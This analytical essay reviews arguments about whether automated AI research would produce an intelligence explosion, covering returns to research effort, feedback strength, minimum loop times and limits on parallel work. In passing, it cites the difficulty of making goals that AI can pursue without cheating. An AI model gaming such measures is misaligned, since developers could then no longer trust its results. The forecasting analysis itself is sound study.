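Results such as 57% look too precise for a model whose inputs are mostly guesses. Forethought itself calls the simulation a "back-of-the-envelope calculation", warns of "garbage in, garbage out", and says that readers should take at most one significant figure seriously. It defends a broader conclusion, that AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been recently and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a fundamental change in how AI works.

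This reply deals with the second digit, but the first is also sensitive to assumptions. If the initial speed-up ranged from 1 to 16 instead of 2 to 32, the chance that the jump alone would produce three years of progress in one year would fall from 60% to 35%. That outcome would still be plausible but no longer probable, and five researchers' guesses cannot rule out the lower range.

Forethought also tests two changes to the model. In one, developers use some of their software gains to keep training runs short as progress speeds up, which changes the one-year results by no more than two percentage points. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually in the years before full automation. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changes, but the chance of ten years of progress rises from 17% to 32%, probably because this version assumes higher returns and more room for improvement.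 The broad conclusion is less sensitive to the model's assumptions than the individual probabilities are, especially those for extreme outcomes.

### From better AI research to better AI

All these calculations assume that progress in AI research would make AI better at other things. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) discusses several doubts that readers raised about this assumption. They were responding to his essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), in which he expects automated research to compress a great deal of progress into one year and forecasts superintelligence by 2030.

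One reader, who works with AI every day, reported seeing nothing like the abilities the essay describes. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than humans at almost everything, but argues that it could master AI research early because a computer can check many of the results, as it can in mathematics. Those narrow skills would then improve AI's abilities in general. Although GPT-6 is also uneven (it solves famous mathematical problems but cannot edit Patel's videos), it does almost everything much better than GPT-3 did. AI systems good only at AI research might produce another improvement of that size within a year.

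Chalmers allows that a self-improving skill may lead to other abilities indirectly. For example, an AI that can do AI research but cannot edit videos might still build a system that can.

Cindy Wu objected that most of the work in AI development is turning vague goals into measures that AI can pursue without cheating, and producing the data and practice tasks to go with them. Patel replied that good general measures already exist or are easy to think of. Developers can test how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Methods that succeed on one measure tend to work elsewhere. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, began as a way to improve translation and proved just as useful for generating other text and images.

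Patel describes a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial examples. Machine-learning researchers can do this work without expertise in any other field, so AI systems that replaced them could do it too.

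The study is a good answer to the idea that better data must always come from outside experts, but it covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Wu's objection is stronger for later stages, where a model practises tasks and needs feedback on whether it succeeded. Rediscovering general relativity would be impressive proof of progress, but such achievements are too rare to help a developer choose between two training methods. Chan and colleagues expect the difficulty of getting feedback to vary by field. AI systems can quickly test whether a change to their own software helps, whereas progress in biology may depend on feedback from the physical world that is slower, noisier or more expensive. Even if AI research accelerated itself, the gains could therefore reach such fields much later.

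## The case that progress gets harder faster than AI gets better

Both sides accept that AI research gets harder as it advances. Progress can still accelerate if the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty, so evidence that each advance takes more work than the last does not by itself rule out an explosion.

Sceptics need to show that the difficulty of AI research rises faster than AI's ability to overcome it, which is a stronger claim than that the research gets harder. People call both claims "diminishing returns", so they often treat evidence for the weaker claim as if it supported the stronger one.

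### The complexity brake

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that research should get steeply harder because of a "complexity brake". As scientists understand more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated. Allen and Greaves thought that software with human-level intelligence would require a deep understanding of human cognition, and that the brake would slow progress towards that understanding.

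Developers have since built very capable systems by training them on huge amounts of data, without any such theory of the mind, so that part of the argument has held up poorly. But the brake could also apply to AI systems themselves, which have become complicated and have many specialised teams working on them at once. The Interconnects newsletter essay *Lossy self-improvement* takes this view. It accepts that AI models will become central to their own development and that large, disruptive changes are coming within a few years. But it expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential, because adding agents and computing power also adds loss and repetition.

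In the growth equation, repetition lowers lambda and complexity raises beta, so both reduce r. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also assumes that only part of any gain in research ability survives the development and validation of a new system. The margin for this loss is small for a process with so many steps. If r would otherwise be 1.39, acceleration would stop once the feedback lost about 28% of its strength. If r would otherwise be 1.2, a loss of about 17% would be enough.

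Defenders of an intelligence explosion can reply that the complexity brake is partly a limit on human minds. A human researcher takes years to master one specialism, whereas an AI model can draw on many at once. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith quotes Patel's argument that AI is very persistent and superhumanly good at connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and so finds a lot of "low-hanging fruit". This is a good reason to expect a burst of progress when AI takes over the research, but a weaker reason to expect the burst to continue, because easy discoveries run out, and would do so sooner with millions of AI researchers looking for them.

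### Linear progress from exponential effort

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that what a mind can do depends on its environment as well as its brain. People solve hard problems with the help of language, tools, education and other people, so in his view a better brain in the same surroundings would soon reach the limits those surroundings impose. An AI system that improved only its own code would face the same problem.

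Chollet's main example is science, which already improves itself. Discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which help scientists make further discoveries. The number of scientists has also grown exponentially. Yet in Chollet's view progress has been only linear, because new discoveries become harder to make and a larger community spends more of its time on communication and specialised training.

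Yudkowsky and other defenders answer that science has given scientists better instruments but left their brains much as they were 300 years ago, whereas automated AI research would improve the researcher itself. Intelligence also matters as well as environment, since humans and chimpanzees long lived in similar surroundings and only humans built telescopes. The environment limits AI research less than most sciences, because much of what AI researchers study is software on their own computers. But they still need chips to run their experiments, and Chollet's argument is strongest there.

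The word "linear" can also describe very different rates of return. Suppose a field's research effort doubles every 15 years. If its technology doubles in quality every 10 years, a graph of the number of doublings over time is a straight line, and r is 1.5. If the technology doubles in quality every 30 years, the graph is also a straight line, but r is 0.5. Progress is linear and effort is exponential in both cases, but only in the second would progress slow down if the field's own products did the research. Chollet's observation therefore supports the sceptical conclusion only if progress is linear in the quality of the technology itself, or if quality doubles more slowly than effort does.

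Scientific progress has no agreed unit, so the history of science as a whole can't show which of these is true. Economists have tried to answer the question for single technologies, such as computer chips, where quality is easier to measure.

Princeton CITP, the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, published a mathematical version of the same doubt. It begins with chess, where computers need more and more computing power for each further gain in playing strength. If designing machines is similar, the speed at which a machine improves itself might rise only with the logarithm of its intelligence:

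dI/dt = c × log(I)

Here I is the machine's intelligence and c is a constant. A machine that rose from 10 to 10,000 on this scale would be 1,000 times as intelligent but would improve itself only four times as fast, since the logarithm of 10,000 is four times the logarithm of 10. After a long time T, its intelligence would grow roughly as T × log(T), barely faster than a straight line. So this model produces no explosion, even though every machine designs a better one.

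The post calls it "very plausible" that machine design has returns like these, but admits that nobody can know for sure. The comparison with chess also depends on the scale used to measure progress. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 points to about a hundred to one. If each doubling of computing power adds the same number of points, progress looks slow when measured in ratings but exponential when measured in the odds of winning. For an intelligence explosion, the relevant scale is how much AI research a system gets done, and chess programs provide no evidence about that.

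### Naam's estimate of the feedback

A more direct approach is to measure how much AI improves AI research today and compare this with what a self-sustaining acceleration would need. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, by the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026), does this and concludes that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam accepts that AI already helps improve AI, and he expects progress to remain extremely rapid by the standards of nearly any other technology. But he disputes that the acceleration would sustain itself, even if AI did all the research.

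Naam refers to a model from the Elasticity Institute, Cunningham and colleagues' research group, for the strength of the feedback. In their own calculation, Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. They find that each point AI gains must make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating on its own, without extra staff or chips. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since the launch of coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs with little supervision. Productivity would have to quadruple over ten points, but at 9% a point it would rise only about 2.4-fold.

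If each point makes research 9% more productive and the threshold is 15%, the feedback has about 60% of the required strength and would have to become about 1.7 times as strong. Naam's estimate is 5 to 10 times, which implies that the feedback has only 10% to 20% of the required strength. For that estimate to be consistent with the 15% threshold, each point would have to make research only 1.5% to 3% more productive. If the 9% figure is right instead, the threshold would have to be between 45% and 90%.

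The difference more likely comes from their estimates of how much AI helps today. Naam uses data from OpenAI to argue that the feedback is weak, while Cunningham and colleagues rely on gains reported by engineers. Those reports could easily overstate how much AI speeds up research, because people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and an engineer who writes code twice as fast does not necessarily make discoveries twice as fast. Even the 9% figure is therefore uncertain, and Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough.

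### Why the estimate differs from r

The feedback strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 from Naam and from Cunningham and colleagues describe AI as it is now, when people still do much of the research. They need not contradict the estimates of r in the previous section, where Forethought's median was 1.2, because Forethought's r describes what would happen after full automation.

A simple model connects the two. Suppose that AI supplies a certain share of research effort and humans supply the rest, so that a 10% improvement in AI raises total effort by about 10% multiplied by that share. The strength of the feedback is then:

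strength = AI's share of research effort × r

As before, progress accelerates by itself only when the strength is above 1. The table shows the strength for two values of r, one on each side of the threshold.

| AI's share of research effort | Strength if r is 0.8 | Strength if r is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 1.20 |

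A strength of 0.6 could mean that r is 1.2 and AI supplies half of the research effort, in which case progress would accelerate after full automation. It could also mean that r is 0.8 and AI supplies three-quarters of the effort, in which case progress would slow down after full automation. An r of 1.2 would also be consistent with Naam's range of 0.1 to 0.2 if AI supplied between 8% and 17% of the effort. Naam could therefore be right about the present even if Forethought is right about what happens after full automation.

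A sceptic who argues that the feedback will stay weak because it is weak now has to show that AI already supplies a large share of research effort. If AI supplied 80% of the effort and the feedback's strength were still only 0.2, r would be 0.25 and full automation would change little. Anthropic reports that AI writes more than 80% of its new code, but this doesn't show that AI supplies 80% of its research effort, because people may still have to choose the experiments and judge the results. Naam's argument needs a figure for AI's share of research effort, and nobody has measured it well.

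The model is also too simple because it assumes that AI and human effort can replace each other fairly easily. If they can't, the feedback might stay weak until AI can do almost every task and then strengthen suddenly. Today's measurements would then be an even poorer guide to the period after full automation.

### Whether returns are already falling

Smith summarises Naam's other reasons for doubt. Naam thinks AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, and expects each increase in AI capability to speed up research by less than the last one did. Naam also expects faster progress to require exponentially more computing power and money, and saw no sign in September that progress was accelerating.

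There is good evidence that the cost of progress is rising. According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more than the last. They also fitted an economic model to the data and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. But these findings show only that beta is above zero, which defenders accept.

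Naam's much more important claim is that each gain in capability speeds up research less than the last. If this is true, the feedback from better AI to faster research weakens as AI improves, and higher benchmark scores will not strengthen it. Naam adds that developers may need better AI just to keep progress from slowing. A company could then use far more AI each year without making faster progress.

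Cunningham and colleagues disagree about the direction of the trend. They see ample evidence that the gain in research productivity from each point of capability has recently been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. If the gain has grown over time, an average since the launch of coding agents understates the current gain. AI companies already have data that could resolve the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among staff, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

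The absence of a visible acceleration is weaker evidence than it seems. If the feedback is too weak to sustain itself, it still raises the pace of progress while companies keep adding staff and chips. In the growth equation, the long-run pace is higher than it would be without the feedback by a factor of:

1 ÷ (1 − strength)

With Naam's strength of 0.1 to 0.2, progress would eventually be 11% to 25% faster, which would be easy to miss. With a strength of 0.6, it would be 2.5 times as fast, though the effect would take time to build up. A large and lasting speed-up from AI would therefore count against Naam's estimate without showing that an explosion was under way. METR has since attributed most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, evidence Naam did not have in September.

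### Short tasks inside AI companies

Naam's follow-up two months later, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), compares forecasts of AI's time horizon with new data that OpenAI and Google report about real work inside their companies. A time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for a task that an AI system completes with a given probability. Naam uses 80%.

Forecasters often convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a time horizon on METR's benchmark. For the best models of early September, this gives 26.7 hours. Naam reports that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Part of the gap arises because the companies had not measured the best models. When Naam compares the same models, the forecasts are still 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google.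 The forecasts in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, are 111 and 114 times too high.

Naam attributes the gap to how researchers build benchmarks. A computer must be able to mark each task as a success or a failure, which favours well-defined problems over the messier work that researchers do. METR recognises this problem and has been trying to make its tasks more realistic.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain, partly because 80% success is a severe requirement when some requests are unclear or impossible. If one in ten requests is impossible for anyone, a model must succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the two companies that published data. Even if the true factor is well below 33, it is fair to conclude that benchmark scores greatly overstate how much research AI can do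 alone.

This is strong evidence against forecasts that AI will soon do months of research without help. It is weaker evidence about what happens afterwards, because a system that can handle only 12-minute tasks today might have high or low returns once it can handle all research tasks. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted, and this does bear on the later period. If large gains on benchmarks bring only small gains in real research, a large improvement in AI software adds only a little to the effective research workforce, and the condition for acceleration would be harder to meet even after full automation.

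Having more agents might not make up for their short horizons. Smith describes another essay in which Naam argues that large groups of AI agents are less effective than many people believe. If he is right, lambda is low, and the huge workforces in the previous section would add much less than one would expect from their size.

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and Naam acknowledges that better data or an unexpected breakthrough could change the conclusion. The estimate of 5 to 10 times is best understood as a measurement of weak feedback in 2026, not a limit on how strong the feedback could become.

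### How much evidence an explosion needs

It may be enough for a sceptic's case that nobody has shown r to be above 1 over a wide enough range; the sceptic does not have to show that r is below 1. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, took this position against Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the creators of *AI 2027*, in a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

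According to Erdil, a software-driven intelligence explosion would require AI to keep improving AI through many tenfold gains in efficiency before the feedback fades, with no extra chips and no new data beyond what AI generates. The result would be something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil does not rule this out, but argues that the evidence is too weak to make it likely in the next three years.

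This is a modest claim, and Forethought's simulation partly supports it, giving only about a 20% chance of ten years of progress within a year. So even researchers who think progress would probably accelerate do not expect an explosion as large as the one Erdil describes.

The large improvements in software since 2019 also came while developers were getting more chips every year. Cunningham and colleagues note that progress in algorithms has historically depended on this growth in computing power. If some of the best improvements only work on larger systems, or if researchers need larger experiments to find them, returns could fall once the stock of chips stops growing. An estimate of r from past data would then be too high for a period when the stock of chips is fixed.

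Kokotajlo replies that AI research appears close to full automation, and that progress will more likely than not accelerate a lot once it is fully automated. Present weaknesses, such as AI's need for far more data than a human, would then disappear fairly quickly. But this reply relies on the acceleration to remove an obstacle that might prevent the acceleration. It works if automated researchers can find more data-efficient methods while they still need a lot of data themselves. This is possible, since human researchers also improve AI systems without first making them as efficient as people, but the automated researchers would have to find these methods early enough to keep the feedback going.

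Expert opinion does not settle the question. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as if it were the natural result of automating AI research, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers know more about unpublished progress, but they also have more reason to believe their work is important. The sample is a poor guide to the whole field because 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part, and the interviewers found some participants by searching for publications on recursive self-improvement.

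## The case for a fast but limited acceleration

AI research could become many times faster after full automation and then stay at roughly its new speed. Ord makes the most detailed case for this possibility. He accepts that each AI system may help build a better one, and that this could speed up progress a great deal. But each round of improvement takes time, and Ord doubts that AI can keep shortening the rounds indefinitely.

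### What a mathematical singularity requires

In the growth equation, whenever r is above 1, the growth exponent is also above 1, which produces a mathematical singularity. Moravec (2003) shows in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that even a small excess is enough. If the unit of time is how long the first doubling would take at the initial pace, the technology becomes infinitely good after 1 unit with a growth exponent of 2, after 10 units with an exponent of 1.1, and after 100 with 1.01. The singularity comes later as the exponent approaches 1, but it disappears only when the exponent is exactly 1 and growth is exponential.

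In an earlier model of computers that improve computers, a surprisingly small change in assumptions separates exponential growth from a singularity. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) assumes that computers produce knowledge at a rate that depends on their total power. If that power rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. If knowledge makes each computer faster and also increases the number of computers, total power rises with the square of knowledge, and there is a singularity.

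Ord asks whether such results depend on raising A to a power, and so lets the pace of progress be any function of current capability, f(A). The time needed for a small gain is the size of the gain divided by the pace. Adding up all the gains gives the time needed to reach infinity:

t* = ∫ dA ÷ f(A), from the starting level of A to infinity

There is a singularity if this total is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. Three examples show what it demands:

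- If f(A) = A, every doubling takes the same time. The total is infinite and growth is exponential.
- If f(A) = A × log A, successive doublings take roughly 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of the time of an early one. They shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their sum to be finite.
- If f(A) = A^1.39, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Infinitely many of them fit into about 4.2 times the length of the first.

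If A grows at a rate proportional to A × log A, its growth accelerates forever, but A never becomes infinite on any date. This growth is double-exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. In Moravec's version, a technology improves 5.6-fold by the end of the first unit of time, 595-fold by the end of the second and 194-million-fold by the end of the third. If the logarithmic factor is squared, there is again a singularity, with A becoming infinite in a finite time.

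Such growth could occur if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rises with the logarithm of A, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. Ord admits that few functions lie in this narrow range, and that duplicated work or harder problems could easily push growth out of it. In a continuous model, acceleration without a singularity is therefore mostly a theoretical possibility.

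### Why loops of fixed length cannot reach infinity

Continuous models, such as the growth equation, ignore the delay between finding an improvement and using it. This delay makes real feedback arrive in steps. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from the loudspeaker it feeds. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. These are often too short for people to notice, but in AI development a step can last for months.

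If the generation time never changes, a singularity is impossible, however much each loop improves capability. Ten years contain only 40 loops of three months, and 40 finite improvements add up to a finite improvement. Suppose capability starts at 1 and each loop adds the square of its current value. If capability grew continuously under this rule, it would reach infinity in the time that one loop takes. In separate steps, it rises from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442, but it never becomes infinite. Capability also stays finite if the loops get shorter, as long as they never fall below some minimum length.

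Ord proves that a model built from such loops has a singularity if, and only if, two conditions hold:

1. The generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, so that infinitely many loops fit into a finite period.
2. Capability grows without bound as the loops continue.

A singularity requires that infinitely many loops fit into a finite time and that capability grows without limit across them. Exceeding one condition does not make up for failing the other. If the loops take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year and so on, their total time is infinite, so there is no singularity even if each loop multiplies capability by a larger factor than the last. If each loop instead takes 90% as long as the last, infinitely many fit into ten times the length of the first, and a singularity follows even if every loop adds the same small amount of capability.

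Most forecasts use doubling times, which can hide this difference. A one-second loop that doubles capability has the same doubling time as a two-second loop that quadruples it. If a company released a new system every three months, with a bigger improvement each time, its doubling time would shrink towards zero while its generation time stayed the same.

### What a minimum loop time changes

Ord retells a simple model of an explosion through shorter loops that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years and that AI takes over the research behind this trend. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … is 4, so computers become infinitely fast after four years. Like Chalmers's similar example,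 the model assumes each doubling takes the same amount of thought.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than some minimum time, because somebody still has to build and test the new machines.

| Minimum time for a doubling | Speed after 4 years | Speed after 5 years | Eventual growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | infinite | – | – |
| 1 month | 64 times | 262,144 times | 4,096-fold |
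| 3 months | 32 times | 512 times | 16-fold |
| 6 months | 16 times | 64 times | 4-fold |
| 12 months | 8 times | 16 times | 2-fold |

Any minimum doubling time rules out a singularity, but its length greatly affects how much growth accelerates. Before AI took over the research, speed doubled about every two years. AI research makes doublings twice as frequent if the minimum is a year, and 24 times as frequent if it is a month.

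Progress can also keep accelerating despite a minimum loop time. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the AI workforce improves continuously and software quality becomes infinite after 19 months. If the workforce instead improved only once every three months, when a new system incorporated everything discovered since the last one, software after 18 months would be about 18 times as good as at the start, compared with about 1,900 times in the continuous version. The pace of progress would take about 27 months to rise tenfold, instead of 17. But it would keep rising, and software would be about 1,900 times as good as at the start after 30 months.

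So progress might not settle at a steady pace even if a singularity is ruled out. It does in the table only because every loop exactly doubles the speed. In the growth equation, if loops have a fixed length, each one brings a larger percentage gain than the last when r is above 1 and a smaller gain when r is below 1. A fast but steady pace requires either an r of almost exactly 1 or some further limit on how much research a company can do in each loop.

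### Research that has to happen in sequence

Trammell (2026), *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, discusses a limit of this kind. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least make twice as many of the same goods, but a research team that doubles in size gains almost nothing by making every discovery twice. Additional researchers, human or machine, help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time, and combine the results.

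Trammell imagines a factory where robots make robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many ideas at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". Useful research effort is then limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology.

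In the past, Trammell thinks, researchers were usually the scarcer of the two. Full automation could reverse this by increasing their number very quickly. What happens next depends on how fast the ability to use them in parallel improves:

- If it keeps up with the research workforce, r determines the outcome as before.
- If it grows more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
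- If it grows only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the pace of progress without making it rise indefinitely.

In this model, an r above 1 no longer guarantees an explosion, though an r below 1 still rules one out. This weakens the central argument for self-accelerating progress, which relies on past growth rates to predict the outcome. Those rates come from a period when research teams were small enough that the limit may rarely have mattered.

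Two features of AI research make the limit plausible. First, parts of every training run and experiment consist of calculations that need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow a company to run more experiments at the same time, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each one. Second, a company cannot avoid this sequence by trying every possible model at once. A model with 10 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers) would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions even if each parameter could take only two values. Storing them all with today's technology would require a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

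The AI systems must also coordinate. A million of them are useful only if they pursue different ideas and learn from one another's results. They have an advantage over people because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and records without years of training. But copies also share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

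Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, despite this possible limit. Developers may learn to make AI systems more varied than any human team. The systems may also become more intelligent, which would speed up research without a larger workforce. The argument is mainly a reason to be much more uncertain about timing, since nobody knows how many AI researchers could work together productively or how quickly that number would rise.

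### The length of training runs

Training is the most obvious source of a minimum loop time. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects that growth to stop around 2027, when runs reach about nine months, because longer runs would not make economic sense.

This trend is the opposite of what an explosion needs, but it is weak evidence about what would happen during one. Companies choose long runs partly because they have time to wait. If software were improving ten times as fast, a nine-month run would be badly out of date before it finished, so companies would have a strong reason to prefer shorter ones.

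Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would still delay the acceleration. It starts from a rough guess that software has to double about five times for the pace of software progress to double. With retraining, developers need about one more doubling to halve the training time, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

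In a simulation from the same research note, retraining causes a much longer delay. The simulation assumes that full automation arrives suddenly, when training still takes 100 days and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. Without retraining, the model reaches a singularity after about five months. With retraining, it takes 16 months, or 10 months if the first run lasts 30 days. The delay is longer than in the simpler estimate because that estimate assumes companies have already shortened their training runs as progress sped up. Retraining therefore matters more if automation is sudden than if it is gradual.

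Both calculations assume that training can keep getting shorter, which Ord disputes. Halving the computation halves the training time only if enough of the work can still run in parallel, and Forethought concedes that the delay could otherwise be much greater. Developers could also avoid full retraining by repeatedly improving an existing model. Each round would take less time, but Ord expects the gains to run out sooner. An AI agent that keeps rewriting the program around its model, for example, is unlikely to become vastly more capable while the model itself stays the same.

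None of this gives a figure for the minimum. It could be three months, a week or less, and it might fall as AI systems find better ways to train, but a minimum of zero is much less plausible.

### From human speed to machine speed

If generation times have a minimum and each loop improves AI by the same percentage, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to have four phases:

1. Humans do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
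2. AI takes over more of the work and loops become shorter, so the growth rate rises.
3. Loops approach their minimum length, and growth settles into a much faster exponential.
4. Capability nears a ceiling, and growth levels off.

Ord finds the third phase "quite plausible" but doesn't show that each loop would bring the same percentage gain. This is the weakest point in the sequence. If each loop added only a fixed amount, growth would become linear. If the percentage gain kept rising, the acceleration would continue until it reached the ceiling. Trammell's limit on parallel work would make a steady phase more likely, because it could stop a growing workforce from achieving more and more in each loop.

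An intelligence explosion may stop far below perfect intelligence. Progress could run into the limits of current chips, algorithms or data, or AI systems might become too complicated to improve. Different intelligence explosions could therefore end at different levels. Even an ideal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict every chaotic system or win every unfair game.

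A limited acceleration could still be extremely fast. Ord considers a case where AI makes research ten times as fast and nothing else changes. The growth curve keeps its shape, with no singularity or further acceleration, but every year brings a decade of progress. This would easily count as an intelligence explosion. A proof that AI capability cannot become infinite therefore shows very little about whether the next few years would be manageable. That depends much more on the size of the speed-up and the height of the ceiling, and Ord's theorem doesn't determine either.

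### How the choice of measure changes the picture

It is hard to know which phase AI is in, because the shape of a growth curve depends on the scale used to measure it. A score that doubles every year, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, grows exponentially, but its base-2 logarithm grows linearly, from 0 to 1, 2, 3 and 4. Both descriptions are correct, just as a chess player's progress can be measured by rating or by the odds of winning. A claim that AI capability is growing exponentially, or faster, therefore means little without a reason to prefer one scale.

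Whether growth leads to a singularity depends less on the scale used to measure it. If a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, so does its logarithm. But a measure with a maximum cannot become infinite, even if another measure of the same progress does. Suppose an AI system makes a serious mistake once every 100 hours on average, and developers improve it until it makes none. Its average time between mistakes has become infinite, but its success rate on one-hour tasks has risen only from about 99% to 100%.

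An infinite time horizon on METR's measure would be a remarkable achievement, but it would not amount to superintelligence. The horizon could become infinite if a system completed tasks of the type in the benchmark with perfect reliability, however long they were. That system might still be unable to learn from a few examples or have original ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power.

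Software efficiency can mislead in a similar way. Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic efficiency could accelerate without AI capability accelerating too, for instance if there were a hard limit on what models can do. Ord adds that even unlimited computing power might not make today's kinds of AI good at tasks whose answers nobody has a clear way to check.

Rising growth rates are also weaker evidence of a singularity than they look. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, one might infer from the growth equation that a singularity was approaching. But if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, both the rate and capability would still be finite on every date.

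### What data on loop times would settle

Ord suggests that governments could require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for the main stage of training and the later stage in which models practise tasks with checkable answers. Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training would limit progress, and they want reporting rules to cover these processes.

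If loops kept getting shorter as AI took over more of the research, the continuous growth equation would remain a reasonable guide for longer. If they stopped shrinking at two or three months, forecasts of a tenfold speed-up within a year and a half of full automation would probably be too early. Developers would also have to report how much each loop improved their systems, because progress can accelerate even if loops stay the same length, as long as the gains keep growing.

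Such data could neither prove nor rule out a coming singularity, because both of Ord's conditions concern what happens over infinitely many future loops. This hardly matters in practice, because a government that wants to know whether the next two years could bring a decade of progress needs to know how short the loops are now, how quickly they are shrinking and how much each one achieves.

The limit on parallel work needs a different test. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. Fixing the time helps to distinguish the inefficiency of parallel work from the rising difficulty of the research. The results would show the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools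 increase that size. They might not carry over to millions of agents working on a leading company's largest models, where each experiment takes longer and mistakes cost more.

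## How steeply returns to AI research diminish

Whether progress speeds up after full automation depends mainly on r, the returns to research effort, unless slow training runs or limits on parallel work intervene. Researchers have estimated r for the US economy, for a chess program and for several kinds of AI. Most central estimates for AI are above 1, but the estimate based on the best data is below 1, and most of the uncertainty ranges include 1.

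### Falling research productivity

The method comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared growth in research effort with growth in its results. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of the evidence, computer hardware, agriculture and drug development all needed substantially more research labour to keep improving at the same rate.

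For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues put r at about 0.32. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) re-examines the same data. Between 1948 and 2014, research effort grew by an average of 5.15% a year, while productivity (the output from given amounts of labour and capital) grew by 1.41%. Dividing 1.41 by 5.15 gives an r of 0.27, and a fuller statistical analysis gives about 0.25. At an r of 0.25, doubling research effort raises productivity by only about 20%.

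If AI software had returns this low, progress would slow sharply after full automation. But the link between effort and results in these data is weak. Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing investment in intellectual property by a typical researcher's wage. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out, by the usual statistical standards, that effort measured this way had no effect on productivity. Other critics had already objected to the measures of effort, especially for computer chips. So the figure of 0.32 is a reason to take low returns seriously, but a poor guide to the returns in AI software.

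### From growth rates to an estimate

The simplest estimate of r needs only two growth rates. For language models, one can make it in three steps:

1. Count the doublings of software quality. A common estimate is that the training compute needed for a given performance falls to a third every year. Tripling efficiency is 1.58 doublings a year.
2. Count the doublings of research effort. Ho and Whitfill found that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.34-fold a year after the release of ChatGPT, which is 1.23 doublings.
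3. Divide 1.58 by 1.23. The result is an r of about 1.3.

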